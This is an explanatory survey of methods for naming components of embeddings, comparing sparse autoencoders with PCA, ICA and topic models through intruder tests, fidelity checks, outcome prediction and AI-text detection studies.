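People can take all of these tests, but language models now do most of the judging because they are cheaper. The models have biases that people may not share. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to pick words at certain positions in the list. They repeated each intruder test five times with the words rotated, and counted the intruder as found if the model picked it at least three times.

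*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) replaces the judge with a measure of how far a component's top words are from each other and from the intruder. This is fast and repeatable, but methods that group nearby vectors, such as k-means, should do well on it almost by construction.

Word lists also describe components for tone or length poorly, so these components may fail an intruder test even if a reader could name them after looking at five texts. The fidelity check is therefore more relevant to an audit than the intruder test. A theorem also links fidelity to how well the named concept predicts an outcome.

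### How the scores favour sparse components

All of these procedures start from a component's extremes, either the top five abstracts or the top twenty words. If a component is zero on most texts and large on a few, those few are clearly separated from the rest. On a principal component, a text can reach the top by combining several moderately relevant properties, so the five highest texts may have little in common, which makes the component harder to name. But the procedures also don't test whether the label fits the intermediate scores that a principal component gives to thousands of texts, whereas a sparse component has few nonzero scores outside its extremes.

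The fidelity check also needs texts where the component is inactive. An SAE component has many of these, and most are easy to tell from the active ones. With 3,072 components and 16 active per text, the average component is active on 0.5% of texts, or about 800 of the 153,000 computer science abstracts. Suppose a vague label fits all 800 and 10% of the rest, or another 15,200. Three random inactive abstracts will all fall outside the label 73% of the time, so the label will usually get a perfect score, even though only one in twenty of the abstracts it fits activates the component. Drawing the inactive texts from those most similar to the active ones would make the test harder.

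In PCA, almost no score is exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off for counting a component as absent, and the result depends on that choice. Comparing the top-scoring texts with the bottom-scoring ones tests whether the contrast between the two ends can be named, while comparing them with texts in the middle tests whether the top end can be named on its own. The judge could instead predict each text's exact score, but that is much harder than deciding whether an SAE component is on or off.

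Signed components also need two descriptions, one for each end. If the labelling prompt includes only the highest-scoring texts, the low end of a principal component goes unlabelled. If the prompt presents texts from both ends as examples of "strongly active", a single label has to cover opposites, such as complaints and praise. A simple remedy is to split each signed component into a positive and a negative half and label them separately. This puts PCA and ICA in the same format as an SAE, but it doubles the number of labels to test.

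When an SAE gets a better naming score than PCA, some of the difference may come from the scoring method. The rest may well be real, because a property that most texts lack is easier to describe in a short phrase than one that texts have to varying degrees.

### An SAE against eight topic models

Girrbach and Akata compared their SAE with other topic models, so they didn't have this problem with signed components. They used five collections: 18,846 newsgroup posts, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 50,000 Yelp reviews, 219,507 *Daily Mail* articles and about 1.2 million tweets. For each collection they trained an SAE with 3,072 components on embeddings from the model Granite-R2.

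An SAE component has no words attached, so an added labelling step assigns words to it. This step models each word in a document as a draw from a mixture. With probability 0.3, the word comes from a background distribution of common words. Otherwise, it comes from one of the active components, chosen with probability proportional to its activity. The fitting procedure finds a word distribution for each component so that together they make the observed documents most probable, with extra weight on words that occur in few documents.

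Because 3,072 components is far more than the usual number of topics, the components are then merged. Each component is represented by the average of the ordinary word embeddings of its most probable words, weighted by probability. K-means groups these averages into 50 to 500 clusters, and the words from all the components in a cluster are combined to form a topic.

Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft, was the judge for all scores. In the intruder test, it was given five of a topic's top 20 words and one word from another topic, the intruder. With 50 topics, it found the intruder 54.3% of the time for the SAE and 44.6% for the next-best method, TSCTM. With 500 topics, it did so 40.5% of the time for the SAE and 31.8% for the next-best method, CombinedTM. Guessing gives 16.7%. The SAE also had the highest coherence ratings, 77 against 70 with 50 topics and 71 against 60 with 500.

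These are averages over five collections, and they hide a good deal. CombinedTM is one of only two rivals that use document embeddings, as the SAE does, while the others work from word counts. Its intruder accuracy compares with the SAE's as follows, in per cent:

| Collection | SAE, 50 topics | CombinedTM, 50 | SAE, 200 | CombinedTM, 200 | SAE, 500 | CombinedTM, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
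| Newsgroups | 49.2 | 45.6 | 41.3 | 44.1 | 36.8 | 43.5 |
| IMDB | 51.0 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 16.9 |
| Yelp | 48.8 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 48.8 | 37.9 | 43.3 |
| *Daily Mail* | 67.2 | 54.8 | 60.8 | 44.5 | 54.2 | 38.3 |
| Tweets | 55.4 | 16.8 | 45.9 | 18.4 | 38.7 | 17.1 |

CombinedTM failed completely on the tweets, where it collapsed into nearly identical topics. Without the tweets, the SAE averages 54% with 50 topics and CombinedTM averages 47%, which is about half the gap over all five collections. On Yelp, CombinedTM was ahead at every size in the table, though it collapsed there with 300 topics. The SAE's clearest advantage is that it never collapsed. This matters less to an analyst who can inspect a few runs and discard the failures than to one who runs the method once and trusts the result.

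The diversity results depend on the measure. Girrbach and Akata mainly used word mover's distance, which is the average distance in word-embedding space between the top words of one topic and those of another. By that measure, the SAE came second to TSCTM at every number of topics, with 3.67 against 3.87 for 50 topics. By the share of top words that are unique, the SAE ranked fourth or fifth of the nine methods. Girrbach and Akata prefer the distance because the share of unique words has to fall as topics are added, since 500 topics have 10,000 top words in total and the vocabulary contains only 5,000. This makes the share unsuitable for comparing 50 topics with 500, but doesn't affect the ranking of methods with the same number of topics.

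They also tested whether topics fit the documents in which they are active, which is closer to a fidelity check. For each document, they gave Phi-4 one active topic and one inactive topic and had it label each as relevant or irrelevant. The labels were correct 66.5% of the time for the SAE's topics, against 61.7% for the next best method, AVITM, and 50% for guessing. Nearly all the errors were on active topics. Phi-4 labelled only 38% of the SAE's active topics as relevant, though this was still the highest share for any method (AVITM had 29%). Some of these topics may have been only weakly active, and broad topics are hard to recognise in a short text. Still, a topic's word list can be coherent and give a poor idea of which documents the topic appears in.

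### What the topic-model comparison left out

Girrbach and Akata excluded BERTopic because it assigns each document to at most one topic, which they consider a different definition of topic modelling. This is a fair reason not to compare document mixtures, but a weaker one for skipping the intruder test and the coherence rating, since these need only a list of words for each topic, which BERTopic produces.

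The comparison also doesn't test PCA, ICA or plain k-means with the same labelling step. K-means would have been easy to add, because each document belongs to one cluster and the labelling step would learn a word distribution for each cluster, with the common words removed. PCA and ICA components would first have to be split into positive and negative halves, because the mixture can't contain negative proportions.

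Without these baselines, it isn't clear what produced the SAE's lead. The embeddings alone don't explain it, because CombinedTM and FASTopic used embeddings too. The merging step, which the other models lacked, might explain some of it. It groups components whose words have similar embeddings, so the merged topics will tend to have top words with related meanings, which is what the intruder test and the coherence rating measure. In effect, this step applies k-means to components instead of documents. Applying k-means directly to the document embeddings would show how much the SAE adds.

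The share of words from the background distribution seems not to matter much. When Girrbach and Akata varied it from 0.1 to 0.9, intruder accuracy with 50 topics stayed between 52.7% and 56.3%. At 0.9 the topics were about as diverse as TSCTM's, but the coherence rating dropped from about 77 to 70.

### ICA on word embeddings

The best evidence that ICA produces nameable components comes from embeddings of single words. Musil and Mareček trained word2vec, a standard word-embedding method, on a large corpus of news and parliamentary proceedings. They extracted 512 components with ICA and tested both directions of each, for a total of 1,024 tests. Each test had four top words and one intruder.

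Three human annotators found the intruder word in an average of 426 tests for ICA and 317 for the original coordinates, compared with 205 expected from guessing. If annotators always succeed when a list has a common meaning and guess when it doesn't, about 276 ICA directions and 141 original coordinates can be named. All three annotators picked the right word in 190 tests for ICA and 90 for the original coordinates.

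GPT-3.5 gave the same ranking, with 467 for ICA and 292 for the original coordinates. This test also included PCA, which scored 274, slightly below the original coordinates. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA packs as much information as possible into its first components and leaves the rest as noise. An analyst would normally keep only those first components, so testing all 512 puts PCA at some disadvantage.

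Most ICA components had a meaning in only one direction. In about seven out of ten components, over 70% of the words that depended most on the component were on the same side of zero, and which side was arbitrary. A nameable ICA component is therefore much like an SAE component, with values near zero for most words and large values for a small group. Testing both directions of every component underrates ICA, because the second direction usually has nothing to name.

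Some components were very narrow, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David. Others combined well. For example, multiplying a component for sounds by one for animals ranked "growl", "barking" and "purr" highest.

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Hiroaki Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on word embeddings for seven languages, with 50,000 words per language and 300 coordinates per word, then used translations to look for matching components. Many ICA components had clear counterparts in the other languages, including those for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. PCA components matched less well. The embeddings came from separate collections of text, so a component that appears in both Hindi and Spanish is unlikely to be an accident of either collection. The ICA components also matched those from BERT, a language model, although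 BERT's token vectors are activations, not text embeddings.

Whole texts may be harder for ICA than single words. "Ferrari" has high values on the components for cars and for Italian things, and little else. A restaurant review may mention food, prices, staff and a parking problem, and its embedding has to represent them all. The more independent concepts a vector combines, the closer its values tend to be to a bell curve, and ICA relies on departures from a bell curve to find components. S³ shows that ICA can run on document embeddings, but ICA's lead over PCA on words doesn't establish how large its lead would be on documents.

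### One procedure for every method, on satellite data

None of these studies applies the same naming test to PCA, ICA, NMF and an SAE on embeddings of whole texts. Benson and colleagues compared all four, but on embeddings of satellite pixels. One of their two main datasets, AlphaEarth, has 64 coordinates per pixel. They sampled 210,000 patches of land, each 640 metres wide, and kept nearly half for testing.

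A language model can't read a pixel and write a label, so one study compared the components with published maps of land cover, roads, soils and so on instead of naming them. It used a component's value to predict whether a pixel belongs to a map class, such as "cropland", and computed the AUC. A component whose value is low for pixels in the class also counts, so an AUC of 0.3 becomes 0.7. As a control, the study included an SAE with fixed random component vectors and trained only the encoder that chooses which of them to use.

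The table shows two of the results for AlphaEarth. The reconstruction figures are for up to 16 active components per pixel. The last two columns show how many of 159 map classes at least one component in the full set could detect, at two thresholds.

| Method | Variance explained | Classes with AUC ≥ 0.60 | Classes with AUC ≥ 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 32.5% | 151 | 147 |
| PCA | 69.6% | 153 | 143 |
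| ICA | 69.6% | 149 | 128 |
| NMF | 68.4% | 139 | 114 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 93.4% | 111 | 87 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97.3% | 140 | 116 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 97.0% | 146 | 126 |
| SAE with random component vectors | 77.5% | 129 | 110 |

The trained SAEs reconstruct their inputs far better than the other methods do. When Benson and colleagues selected 16 PCA components separately for each pixel, as an SAE does, PCA explained 88% of the variance, closing about two thirds of the gap to the BatchTopK SAE.

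The SAEs have no such lead in detecting known classes. PCA covers more classes than any SAE, although it has 64 components and the SAEs have 1,024. The coverage figures come from single runs, so small differences may not mean much.

The SAEs looked much better when Benson and colleagues counted how many concepts each component responds to. They sorted the map classes into 20 groups, such as water, forest and built-up land, and treated a component as matching a group if it detected at least one of the group's classes with an AUC of at least 0.65. The median original coordinate matched 12 groups, and the median principal component matched 9. In the Matryoshka SAE, 88% of components matched at most one group.

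Although 88% of the components matched at most one group, 80% matched none and only 8% matched exactly one, so this result isn't clear evidence that the components can be named. A component that matches no group may represent a concept missing from the maps, or nothing that a person would recognise. The SAE with random component vectors did just as well, with 89% matching at most one group.

Benson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. Suppose a component is active on a share p of the pixels in a class and on no others. A random pixel from the class then has a higher activation than a random pixel outside it with probability p, and otherwise both activations are zero. Since a tie counts as half, the AUC is p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. An AUC of 0.65 therefore requires p to be at least 0.3. But with 16 of 1,024 components active on each pixel, the average component is active on only 1.6%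 of pixels, so most components can't reach 0.65 for any large class, whatever they represent.

A second score, taken from work on vision models, had a similar bias. It averages the similarity of satellite images over pairs of places, giving more weight to pairs where the component has high values. On AlphaEarth, the trained SAEs scored between 0.46 and 0.47. PCA and ICA both scored 0.262, exactly what a component that is equally active everywhere would get. The score rescales each component to run from 0 to 1, so if a signed component's values cluster around the middle, nearly every place gets a similar weight and the result is close to the average over all places. The SAE with random component vectors scored 0.437, close to the trained SAEs.

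The strongest SAE components were also less distinct from PCA than these scores suggest. Six components accounted for 40% of the total squared activity in the Matryoshka SAE. For five of the six leading principal components, the SAE component closest in direction was one of those six, and it covered only one end of that principal component. Splitting each principal component in half before scoring would therefore have made the comparison fairer.

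It is uncertain how much of this applies to text, because pixels vary smoothly across a region, maps contain only concepts that someone has already charted, and 64 coordinates are few compared with the 1,536 in text-embedding-3-small. But Benson and colleagues repeated the count of matching groups on an embedding with 768 coordinates, where 94% of the trained SAE's components matched at most one group, as did 92% of the components with random vectors and 35% of principal components.

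The AUC formula, at least, holds for any data. Suppose a fifth of restaurant reviews complain about service, and an SAE component is active on 0.5% of all reviews, every one of them such a complaint. The component covers 2.5% of the complaints, so its AUC for the concept is 0.51. Its fidelity to a narrower label, such as "complains that the waiter ignored the table", could still be excellent. To detect the broad concept, an analyst would have to combine many such components or train a separate detector. Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison of SAE and PCA on text is more direct because it used a judge to match descriptions to texts instead of a fixed list of classes. They counted 18 nameable components for the SAE and 4 for PCA.

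## Tests of recovering known topics and predicting outcomes

A component's name is useful if it leads to a finding, for example that headlines that include a question for the reader get fewer clicks. For text embeddings, Movva and colleagues made the fullest comparison on this point. They tested their method, HypotheSAEs, against BERTopic and two methods built on language models, first on tasks with known answers and then on real outcomes.

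### From embeddings to tested hypotheses

HypotheSAEs has four stages:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the embeddings. Sizes ranged from 32 components with 4 active, for Wikipedia articles, to 4,096 with 32 active, for speeches in Congress.
2. Select components with an L1-penalised regression (the lasso), adjusting the penalty until exactly as many remain as the analyst wants hypotheses, usually 20.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts where a selected component is strongly active and ten where it is weakly active, and ask for a concept that separates them. Repeat this three times and keep the phrase with the highest fidelity.
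4. Have GPT-4o-mini mark every held-out text for each phrase, then regress the outcome on the marks.

Fidelity in the third stage is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts fitting the phrase that strongly activate the component, and recall is the share of strongly activating texts that fit the phrase. Movva and colleagues computed the score on 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts, which is a harder test than using random inactive texts in place of the weakly activating ones.

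The fourth stage no longer uses the SAE, so the results measure how well the phrases predict. All the methods can therefore be compared in the same way, including those that have no components. Movva and colleagues also gave BERTopic the same embeddings as the SAE. They chose the SAE's size by how well the selected components predicted the outcome on validation texts, and they chose BERTopic's minimum cluster size in the same way from six values between 10 and 500.

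The other two methods use a language model much more heavily. NLParam trains a neural network to predict the outcome from embeddings, uses a language model to name the units of one narrow layer, and keeps a name only if marking the training texts with it improves the prediction. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples, then to generate new ones from the examples that the first hypotheses predicted incorrectly.

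### Recovering known topics

For the tasks with known answers, Movva and colleagues used about 12,000 Wikipedia articles in 69 categories and about 21,000 congressional bills in 70. They created an outcome that was 1 for texts in any of the five most common categories and 0 for the rest. The methods received only this outcome and had to identify the five topics that defined it. A harder Wikipedia task used fifteen topics.

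Movva and colleagues then paired each true topic with one hypothesis. They used an F1 score to measure how closely the texts marked as fitting the hypothesis matched the texts in the topic. To compare the wording, they had GPT-4o rate the two descriptions as the same (1), related (0.5) or distinct (0). They used AUC to measure how well all the hypotheses together predicted the outcome.

| Task and measure | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
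|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 5 topics: F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wording | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics: F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Wording | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Bills, 5 topics: F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Wording | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

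On the five-topic Wikipedia task, HypotheSAEs identified episodes of *The Simpsons* almost exactly, with an F1 of 0.92. Its phrase "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" received the top score for wording but an F1 of only 0.52. The true category was Atlantic cyclones, so storms in other oceans presumably counted as errors. Other phrases were too narrow, such as New York state routes for all roads in the northeastern United States, or too broad, such as historical battles for battles since 1800. BERTopic produced several hypotheses about state highways and none about battles.

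BERTopic assigns only one topic to each text, but this should do little harm here because each article has one category. Its lower scores are more likely due to duplicate hypotheses, since two hypotheses about highways take up two of the five places.

The two methods perform about equally on the bills. Their average F1 scores over five topics differ by 0.02, so a change of 0.1 on one topic would eliminate the difference. BERTopic's wording was closer to the true topics.

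HypotheSAEs also benefited from a setting that an analyst looking for unknown concepts couldn't choose in the same way. The method normally gives GPT-4o strongly active texts from the top tenth of a component's positive values. For Wikipedia, this produced phrases that were too specific, such as one about Napoleon for a component that responded to European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues therefore widened the range to the top fifth for Wikipedia, to make the phrases about as specific as the known topics, and to the top half for the bills. They compare this choice to setting BERTopic's minimum cluster size, but they chose that size by predictive performance.

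### Predicting clicks, stars and parties

The first real outcome was clicks on headlines. Upworthy, a news site, had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. Movva and colleagues paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each experiment, and the task was to predict which had the higher rate. They trained on 8,800 pairs and kept 4,400 for evaluation. The other outcomes were the star ratings of Yelp reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress of 2005–07.

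Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. Movva and colleagues put the marks for all 20 into one regression and counted the hypotheses that remained significant after Bonferroni correction. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in star ratings that the 20 hypotheses together explain.

| Method | Headlines: significant | Headlines: AUC | Yelp: significant | Yelp: R² | Congress: significant | Congress: AUC |
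|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.76 | 15 | 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 11 | 0.58 | 8 | 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.68 |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. NLParam and HypoGeniC cost more to run as the number of training texts grows, so Movva and colleagues gave them at most 20,000 texts, although there were 200,000 Yelp reviews. HypoGeniC also used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses, the default in its released code, while the other methods used GPT-4o.

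HypoGeniC still predicted Yelp ratings best. One of its phrases, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", explained 67% of the variation by itself. But as Movva and colleagues point out, that phrase says little more than that the reviewer gave few stars. Similarly, a phrase like "is the better answer" might predict a judge's verdicts very well without telling an auditor what the judge rewards.

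Counting significant hypotheses can also reward repetition. The regression penalises overlap, but with 10,000 held-out reviews, several similar phrases can each improve the prediction enough to be significant. Six of the 15 significant HypotheSAEs findings on Yelp concern poor service or staff behaviour. BERTopic's 12 include separate complaints about sushi, Chinese food, Italian food, pizza and breakfast. An owner of several restaurants might well prefer BERTopic's list, even though it predicts ratings less well.

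A significant hypothesis may also reflect something other than what the analyst wants to study. In the speeches, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was associated with Republicans, and BERTopic's hypotheses also linked Senate procedure to Republicans. Republicans held the majority, so this probably reflects who ran the Senate's business more than what they believed. On the headlines, Upworthy's random assignment shows that one headline caused more clicks than another, but not which concept was responsible, because two headlines usually differ in several ways.

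Movva and colleagues also tested whether their hypotheses added anything to earlier research. For Congress, they started with 300 two- and three-word phrases that Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy had linked to one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant alongside the phrase counts. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, for example, but only the corresponding hypothesis specified that the speaker was criticising them.

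For the headlines, Batista and Ross had earlier used a language model to propose five hypotheses, which had an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

### What the comparison with BERTopic shows

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses across the three datasets, and BERTopic produced 23. The headlines dataset accounted for 14 of the 22-hypothesis difference. On the other two datasets combined, HypotheSAEs had a much smaller lead, with 30 against 22.

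BERTopic may have produced only one finding on the headlines because they were compared in pairs. For the SAE, Movva and colleagues subtracted one headline's code from the other's and selected components whose differences predicted the winner. Two headlines for the same article are probably about the same subject, so BERTopic, which gives each headline a single topic, would often give both the same one, leaving no difference to learn from. This is an inference, because Movva and colleagues don't report how many pairs shared a topic, but counting them would be an easy check.

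If the inference is right, BERTopic would have the same problem with an LLM judge that compares two answers to the same question. An analyst could avoid this problem without an SAE by measuring each text's distance to every cluster centre. Two texts in the same cluster would then have different values that the analyst could subtract.

HypotheSAEs' lead over BERTopic also doesn't show that it would beat PCA, ICA, NMF or ordinary k-means, which the main comparison doesn't include. PCA and ICA give graded scores, so they would have no special difficulty with pairs. Naming 20 principal or independent components and marking the texts for them might predict these outcomes as well as the SAE's phrases did.

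### Where predictive information is lost

Movva and colleagues also measured how well a regression predicted each outcome at four stages: from the raw embedding, from all the SAE's components, from the 20 selected components, and from the marks for the 20 phrases. The largest drop in predictive performance came at a different step in each dataset.

On the headlines, replacing the embedding with the SAE's code reduced the AUC by 0.08. Larger SAEs didn't help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to train on. Another method has the most room to improve on the SAE on this dataset. PCA with all its components keeps everything in the embedding that a linear predictor can use, though an analyst would still have to select a few components and name them.

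On Yelp, the SAE's code and the 20 selected components kept most of the predictive information, but R² fell by 0.06 when phrases replaced the components. The phrases may have been inaccurate, GPT-4o-mini may have applied them wrongly, or the yes-or-no marks may have lost information about strength. On Congress, the only loss came from keeping 20 of the 4,096 components. This fits the longer run, which found 33 significant hypotheses.

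Another experiment showed that results depend on how the components are named. Movva and colleagues generated ten candidate names for each of 20 Yelp components, then compared the highest-fidelity names with the lowest-fidelity names. The highest-fidelity names had a median F1 of 0.79 and an R² of 0.76 on held-out reviews, compared with 0.53 and 0.61 for the lowest-fidelity names. For one component, the best name was about disputes over billing or refunds and explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst was about the restaurant's attempts to address a problem and explained almost none.

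Two sets of names for the same components differed by 0.15 in R², more than the 0.11 gap between HypotheSAEs and BERTopic on Yelp. Comparisons of methods therefore need to use similar naming procedures. HypotheSAEs chose among three candidate names by fidelity, a step that BERTopic didn't have. That step doesn't seem to explain HypotheSAEs' lead, at least on Congress, where HypotheSAEs with a single unchecked name per component, at about the cost of BERTopic, still produced 14 significant hypotheses and an AUC of 0.70.

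In the naming prompt, showing the model a sorted list of texts with their activation values lowered the F1 by 0.06 compared with showing two separate groups. Two groups are therefore probably also better for naming principal components, even though the component scores are continuous.

### What a faithful name guarantees

Movva and colleagues prove that a component's name predicts an outcome nearly as well as the component does if the name describes it closely enough. A text is *active* if the component's value exceeds a chosen threshold, and *matching* if the name fits the text. Y is an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a judge prefers the text. The component's separation is the difference in average Y between active and inactive texts, and the name's separation is the difference in average Y between matching and non-matching texts.

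Precision is now the share of matching texts that are active, and recall is the share of active texts that match. Let m be the lower of the two. Let p be the share of texts that are inactive or the share that don't match, whichever is smaller. The theorem states that

|separation of the name − separation of the component| ≤ (1 − m)/p

The proof compares the groups in two steps:

- At least a share m of the active texts also match, and at least a share m of the matching texts are also active. The average outcomes of these two groups can differ only because of texts outside the overlap. Since Y lies between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − m.
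- The mismatched texts also affect the averages of the inactive and non-matching texts. When p is large, these groups are much bigger, so the effect is diluted. It is at most (1 − m)(1 − p)/p.

Adding the two limits gives (1 − m)/p.

Suppose a component has a separation of 0.20, the lower of precision and recall is 0.85, and the smaller inactive share is 0.95. The bound is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the name's separation must be at least 0.04. If the smaller inactive share is 0.5 instead, the bound is 0.15/0.5 = 0.30, which is larger than the component's separation, so the name isn't guaranteed any separation. It may still predict well in practice, because the bound assumes the worst case, in which the mismatched texts have the outcomes that reduce the name's separation most.

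The bound is stronger when a larger share of texts is inactive, which favors sparse components. Splitting a principal component at its median makes half the texts active, so the bound is weak. But the theorem applies to any component with a threshold, so an analyst could count only the top 5% of texts as active. The guarantee would then be as good as for an SAE component, provided that a name fits those texts equally well.

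The guarantee is also more useful for strong effects than for subtle ones. Since the lower of precision and recall can't exceed the F1, a fidelity of 0.79 gives a bound of at least 0.21. Of the 15 significant headline findings, 14 had a separation below 0.21. Some Yelp findings had differences of about 2.5 stars, which is 0.62 when the one-to-five scale is converted to 0 to 1, so subtracting 0.21 would still leave most of the effect.

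However, the measured F1 scores can't be used directly in the formula. Movva and colleagues computed them from equal numbers of strongly and weakly active texts, while the theorem concerns active and inactive texts across the whole collection. Suppose a component is active on 1% of texts, and its name fits 85% of those and 5% of the rest. The name's precision is 0.94 in a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, but 0.15 in the collection. The theorem is a good reason to look for faithful names, but marking held-out texts in the fourth stage gives better evidence for a particular finding.

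### Sorting texts by style

Two other studies used components from a language model's activations instead of text embeddings. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and apply a ready-made SAE with 65,536 components to one layer. They keep each component's highest value across the text's tokens, which gives one long vector per text with a name for nearly every coordinate. The text can come from any source, because Llama only processes it and doesn't need to have generated it.

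Named components let an analyst choose which property to cluster by. Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they concerned the past, present or future. For each property, they kept only the components with relevant names and grouped the paragraphs by the components they shared. This separated the paragraphs by all four properties more precisely than OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large or Instructor, an embedding model that accepts an instruction about what to represent. Both embedding models mostly produced clusters by topic.

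The same thing happened when Jiang and colleagues tried to sort 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by style of reasoning. The dense embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. The SAE components gave one group that used words like "first" and "then", another that used "so" and "since", and a third that went straight to the calculations.

As a check, a language model reassigned each solution to a cluster using only the clusters' descriptions. For the three SAE clusters, 75%, 55% and 73% of solutions returned to their original cluster, compared with 42%, 94% and 98% for the three dense-embedding clusters. Two of the dense clusters were easier to recognise than any of the SAE clusters, but they didn't answer the question about reasoning.

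The comparison is stronger evidence for using named components instead of unnamed vectors than for using SAEs instead of older methods. An analyst could also name PCA or ICA components and keep only the relevant ones, but Jiang and colleagues didn't try this in this test. Llama's activations may also contain more information about style than the embeddings do. On several other datasets, Jiang and colleagues report similar accuracy for SAE and dense clusters, and they acknowledge that SAEs aren't designed to measure text similarity.

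They also tested whether the components could identify a known difference between two sets of texts, such as film descriptions of one genre against a random selection, or answers rewritten in a new tone. They ranked the components by how much more often each was active in one set. GPT-5 then rated how closely the top five matched the true difference, giving an average of 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. One-sentence descriptions of the difference written by GPT-5 itself scored 0.90 and 0.78. When a description listed several items, the rating instructions counted the closest one, which probably helped the five components.

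Jiang and colleagues looked for habits that distinguish Grok-4's answers from those of nine other models. They compared the SAE with alternatives, including one close to ordinary clustering, in which a language model described how the answers to each prompt differed and k-means grouped the embeddings of these descriptions. Both the SAE and this method found that Grok-4 often ends by offering further help, 46 percentage points more often than the next model. The SAE also found that Grok-4 asks for more context, with a difference of 46 points, while the next-largest difference that clustering found was 18 points.

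The SAE had a clearer advantage in finding concepts that occur together. On internet comments and on a mixed collection of texts, its pairs of concepts were more strongly associated than those from a 100-topic model when a language model checked where each concept was present. But the SAE's 61,521 named components form nearly 1.9 billion possible pairs, compared with 4,950 for the 100 topics. A topic model with so few topics may miss an association because neither concept has its own topic.

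### Detecting text written by AI

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAE components on a prediction task with known labels. They trained detectors on 610,000 texts by people and by 41 language models. Their SAEs took as input the activations from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They made predictions using a regression with an L1 penalty, as in HypotheSAEs, but gave it the components' values instead of marks for whether each text matched the components' names.

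They built three versions. The first used ready-made SAEs on the original Gemma, the second adapted those SAEs to the study's texts, and the third used Gemma after fine-tuning to detect AI text, with the SAEs adapted to match. They built each version both with all its components and with only those whose descriptions predicted their activity with a correlation of at least 0.7.

The alternatives were the fine-tuned Gemma itself, a regression on more than 930 linguistic features such as punctuation and parts of speech (gram2vec), and four ready-made detectors. The table gives the AUC on texts like those used in training and on two collections of other texts. It includes ReMoDetect and SpecDetect, each the best ready-made detector on one of those two collections.

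| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| gram2vec | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| SpecDetect | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Original Gemma, ready-made SAEs | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Same, well-described components only | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Original Gemma, adapted SAEs | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Same, well-described components only | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
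| Fine-tuned Gemma with SAEs | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Same, well-described components only | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

On the COLING test set, the SAEs on the original Gemma did much better than the fine-tuned model, but the SAEs on the fine-tuned Gemma did slightly worse than the model itself. This suggests that the better performance on new texts came from the original Gemma's activations and wouldn't require an SAE. A linear probe on the same activations would test this, but the main comparison includes neither a probe nor PCA. Dugan and colleagues claim interpretability as the main benefit, citing earlier work in which classifiers on SAE components did no better than linear probes.

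The names did reveal a formatting problem in another dataset, which contained academic peer reviews. Every detector trained on it, including the one based on linguistic features, separated human reviews from those written by GPT-4o or Llama almost perfectly. One of the strongest components for GPT-4o responded to double colons after bold section headings and was active in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. A detector that relies on such formatting may fail if the prompt asks for plain text.

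Dugan and colleagues also gave a language model the description of each component that contributed to a prediction and had it rewrite the text to remove the property it described. They then compared the change in the detector's output with the component's calculated importance. For the well-described components, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.81 on the peer reviews and 0.41 to 0.62 on the general texts. An auditor could test an LLM judge the same way, by removing a named property from an answer and asking for a new verdict.

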